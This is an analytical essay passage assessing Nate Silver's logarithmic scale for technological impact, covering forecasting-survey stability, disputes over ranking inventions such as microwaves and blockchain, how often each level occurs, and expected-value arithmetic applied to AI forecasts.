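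Narayanan and Kapoor partly fit Mowshowitz's description. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and they are confident that people can keep control in a world without it. But they have partly made the admission he wanted. In a 2025 footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, though he was not very worried about it. He was still arguing that AI is normal technology that October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

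## Whether the scale measures impact consistently

People place an invention on Silver's scale by comparing it with his examples. If two people rate the same invention a level apart, no measurement can show who is wrong. Seismologists, by contrast, calculate an earthquake's magnitude from instrument readings. Two observatories may differ by a tenth or two, but they can compare recordings to find out why.

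*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a survey from the summer of 2025 that used the scale. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public what level AI would reach by the end of 2040. The institute checks most of its forecasts against events and pays prizes for accuracy. It will never do so for this question, which it calls "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

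The institute asked again nine months later, which gives a rough test of how steady such judgments are. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% of returning participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. If each level is a tenfold step, about a quarter of them changed their estimate of AI's impact by a factor of more than ten. Some of this change is probably noise. Forecasts should change with the news, but AI advanced quickly in those months, so it is hard to see what news would have led 11% of participants to lower theirs so much.

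### Disputes over placement

Past inventions should be easier to place, since many of their effects have already happened. But Silver puts blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thinks the microwave should rank above blockchain. He ran polls comparing blockchain with several of Silver's 6s, and it lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. Microwaves then lost heavily to inventions at level 7, so the voters agreed with Silver that microwaves belong below that level.

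Mowshowitz also cited an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwaves had saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, which he would multiply several times to include other benefits. By comparison, all the world's cryptocurrency was worth about $2 trillion in 2024, and he thought that figure was inflated because many coins are hard to sell and the owners of perhaps a fifth of all bitcoin have died or lost access to it.

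The microwave estimate is rough but not absurd. If 100 million households had used microwaves for 40 years, it would work out to about $1,100 per household per year, or 12 minutes saved a day at $15 an hour. The comparison with cryptocurrency is shakier, because the microwave figure adds up past benefits to users, while the cryptocurrency figure is what buyers will pay today for coins, often in the hope that the price will rise. Still, the estimate makes Silver's placement of blockchain hard to defend. Blockchain would need to have produced $45 trillion in benefits to have ten times the impact of the microwave's time savings alone, and little in its use so far suggests anything close. Silver could count blockchain's possible future effects, as he does for nuclear weapons, but then its level would depend on a forecast about cryptocurrency.

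Silver rates credit cards a low 7, while Mowshowitz thinks an 8 is plausible for both credit cards and mobile phones. Mowshowitz also thought that voters who compared microwaves with the 7s had underrated credit cards, "at least if you include debit cards", so the ranking depends partly on what counts as one invention. Electricity easily beat the internet and cars in his polls, though Silver uses all three as examples of an 8. Electricity is harder to rate because other inventions, such as the internet, run on it. If it gets credit for everything that needs it, it belongs well above the internet, but otherwise there is little left to credit it with. The same question will come up whenever scientists use AI to discover a drug, since they could credit the benefits to AI, the drug or both.

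Polls like these can show which of two inventions people consider more important, but not how much more important. Nearly everyone would agree that a metre is longer than 90 centimetres, so a landslide can reflect a small difference. With enough votes on enough pairs, a statistician could calculate distances between inventions, much as chess organisations calculate ratings from wins and losses. But those distances would reflect how consistently voters choose one invention over another, not how many times more it has changed the world. The voters were also people who follow Mowshowitz online, and people who hold cryptocurrency because their national currency is collapsing might have voted differently.

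### How often each level occurs

The second idea Silver borrows from seismology is that each level is ten times rarer than the one below. This is easier to check than the first because it involves counting. The table lists the rates it implies alongside some examples.

| Level | Rate the rule implies | Examples and dates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 a year | The US patent office alone grants more than 300,000 patents a year |
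| 6 | 1 a year | The home microwave, the VCR and the Post-it note, all between the 1960s and 1980 |
| 7 | 1 a decade | Credit cards in the 1950s; social media in the 2000s |
| 8 | 1 a century | Electric power, cars and the internet, within about 110 years |
| 9 | 1 every 1,000 years | Agriculture, the wheel, the printing press and nuclear weapons, within about 12,000 years |
| 10 | 1 every 10,000 years | Human dominance, about 12,000 years ago |

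The rule fails badly at the low end of the scale. A patent is enough for level 3, and even if most American patents covered products that belong at higher levels, there would still be far more 3s than the thousand a year that the rule implies.

The rule also looks doubtful at level 8. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, and the internet reached the general public in the 1990s. That makes three 8s in a period when the rule predicts about one. Three could be luck, since about 8% of centuries would have three or more if 8s arrived at random and averaged one a century. But Silver gave these only as examples. Credit cards and mobile phones, Mowshowitz's two plausible 8s, bring the total to five, and fewer than one century in 200 would have that many. Antibiotics and the aeroplane are obvious candidates too.

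Silver might answer that a century can have several candidates for its leading technology. If every period had five candidates for its level, 8s would still be ten times rarer than 7s, but there would also have been about five 10s in the past ten thousand years. Silver describes only one, at the very edge of that period.

The 9s fit the rule better. It predicts about twelve since the start of agriculture, while Silver names four from that period and thinks there have been ten at most in all of history. The four are unevenly spaced, though. The wheel came roughly 6,000 years after agriculture and Gutenberg's press another 5,000 years later, but nuclear weapons came only 500 years after the press. Major inventions seem to be arriving faster, so an average over all of history probably understates the current rate.

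A single past event can't establish how often level 10 events occur, whichever event is counted. If the last 10 was human dominance, the rule's figure of one every ten thousand years is about right. Second Thoughts instead counts the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, roughly 300,000 years ago, which would make 10s about thirty times rarer.

Taken literally, the rule of one level-10 technology every ten thousand years implies a 0.1% chance of one in any given decade, counting all technologies. In spring 2026, the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI an average chance of 11% of reaching level 10 by the end of 2040, about eighty times what the rule gives for the same period. A forecast so far above the base rate has to rest on evidence about AI itself, such as what current systems can do and how fast they are improving.

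That is a reasonable way to forecast, but in 1940 it would have given about a 1% chance of a new 9 within ten years. Physicists had good reason to go much higher, because they knew by then that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons that can split others. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a stronger objection to base rates of this kind, which is that nobody can learn from past transformations such as the Industrial Revolution whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. The essay uses this point against estimates of extinction risk, but it is an equally good reason not to be reassured by the 0.1%.

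### Why the top level dominates

Suppose AI has a 90% chance of ending up at level 8 and a 10% chance of reaching level 10. Count the impact of an 8 as one unit. A 10 is two tenfold steps higher, so it counts as 100 units, and the expected impact is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 units

The magnitude-10 outcome accounts for 10 of the 10.9 units of expected impact, or about 92%, even though it probably won't happen. This is why people who reason from expected value pay so much attention to the top of the scale.

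Nobody has measured the size of the scale's steps, and different step sizes give very different results even if the probabilities stay the same.

| Each level multiplies impact by | Impact of a 10 compared with an 8 | Share of expected impact from the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 31% |
| 3 | 9 times | 50% |
| 10 | 100 times | 92% |
| 32 | About 1,000 times | 99% |

If the levels are only an ordering, they don't show how much more impact one level has than another. A 10 would have more impact than an 8, but the difference could be 1% or a factor of a million. Silver's expected-value case for rating nuclear weapons a 9 would have the same problem, because calculating an expected value means multiplying a probability by an amount of impact, and an ordering doesn't provide amounts.

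Most of the expected impact comes from the top level, which people know least about and which also has no ceiling. Mowshowitz suggests one could call superintelligence an 11, since it would change the fate of the universe and not only of the Earth. If he is right, even the 92% is too low.

How to read the survey depends on whether the scale's levels only rank impact or each represent ten times the impact of the level below. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average level forecast by returning experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Averaging levels treats the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. This fairly describes a typical forecast, but it hides most of the expected impact if the steps are tenfold. In the 2026 survey, experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and the remaining 30% to lower levels. With tenfold steps, those forecasts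 have the same expected impact as a guaranteed 9.1, and level 10 supplies about 80% of it. Nearly the same set of opinions can therefore put AI's impact at about that of electricity or above that of the printing press, depending on whether levels or impacts are averaged.

### Theories of history and false objectivity

Two wider criticisms concern AI forecasts in general. Neither takes Silver's scale as its target, but both bear on it.

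Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who dispute whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about the history and future of technology. They trace this disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead a forecast should look, and what path technology follows over the long run. Like Silver, they separate the size of AI's effect from whether it will be good or bad.

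Their account of Kurzweil shows how much depends on the last of these. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he thinks each one gives way to a successor that improves faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Long before him, in the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated in the same way from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

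Silver's frequency rule also assumes that great inventions arrive at a steady rate throughout history, whereas Kurzweil assumes that the rate keeps rising. Before looking at any AI system, someone who accepts Silver's assumption will start from a tiny chance of a 10, while someone who accepts Kurzweil's may think a 10 is nearly certain. Some of the panelists quoted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also reasoned from history. One thought AI might rival the printing press by giving ordinary people intelligence, as the press had given them information. Another saw parallels with agriculture and steam, but thought AI was different because it would eventually surpass human intelligence.

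Still, technical evidence matters more than Fisher and Severini allow. People can test whether AI can do a month of research without help, and the result should change the forecasts of anyone who isn't fully committed to one view of history.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) that charts and simulations give forecasts of catastrophe an "illusory objectivity". He compares AI forecasts with *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model in the 1970s to predict environmental collapse. Drawing on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, he argues that the numbers in such forecasts turn a political choice into a technical one, so that only certain experts get a say in decisions that affect everyone.

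In Jessica Dai's interview *Probability at the End of the Information Age*, Recht also criticises *On the Edge* for treating probabilities literally as the odds at which a person would bet, and doubts that even Silver works that way. The Point's *The Bookmaker* (2024), a hostile review of the book, argues that putting a number on the future makes the unknown feel known. It also accuses Silver of favouring consensus only when it suits him. He praises one economist for using risk-benefit analysis to argue for a moderate response to COVID-19, but doesn't explain why other prominent economists used the same approach to justify strict lockdowns.

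Some probabilities deserve trust because anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes how John Graunt used London's parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six. Nobody has comparable records for p(doom) or for the chance that AI reaches level 10.

Recht's criticism applies to parts of Silver's scale. The name suggests a measuring instrument, and choosing between 6.8 and 6.9 for the VCR implies a precision that nobody has. The criticism applies even more to expected-impact calculations, because they combine several guesses into a single figure. His complaint about shutting people out applies less, because most people can argue about whether the microwave matters more than blockchain, while few can check a computer model of the world economy.

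### What a rough ranking can still show

The scale can show where people disagree even if nobody knows how far apart its levels are. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the average level among returning participants was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. Superforecasters most often chose level 8 as the likeliest outcome, having favoured level 7 the year before. Experts and superforecasters now broadly agree that AI will probably matter about as much as electricity or cars, while the public expects something closer to credit cards or social media. Asking each group whether AI will be "transformative" would be less informative, because that word could describe any of these outcomes.

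The scale measures impact consistently only if everyone is answering the same question. The institute asked about AI's "net impact", which some people may read as benefits minus harms, though Silver counts the size of the change whether it is good or bad. Someone who expected enormous benefits and equally enormous harms could answer 5 on the first reading and 9 on Silver's. The institute also set a deadline of 2040, while Silver's definitions have none. A person who expects a 10 in the 2070s could reasonably choose 8 for 2040, the same answer as someone who thinks AI will never go higher than 8.
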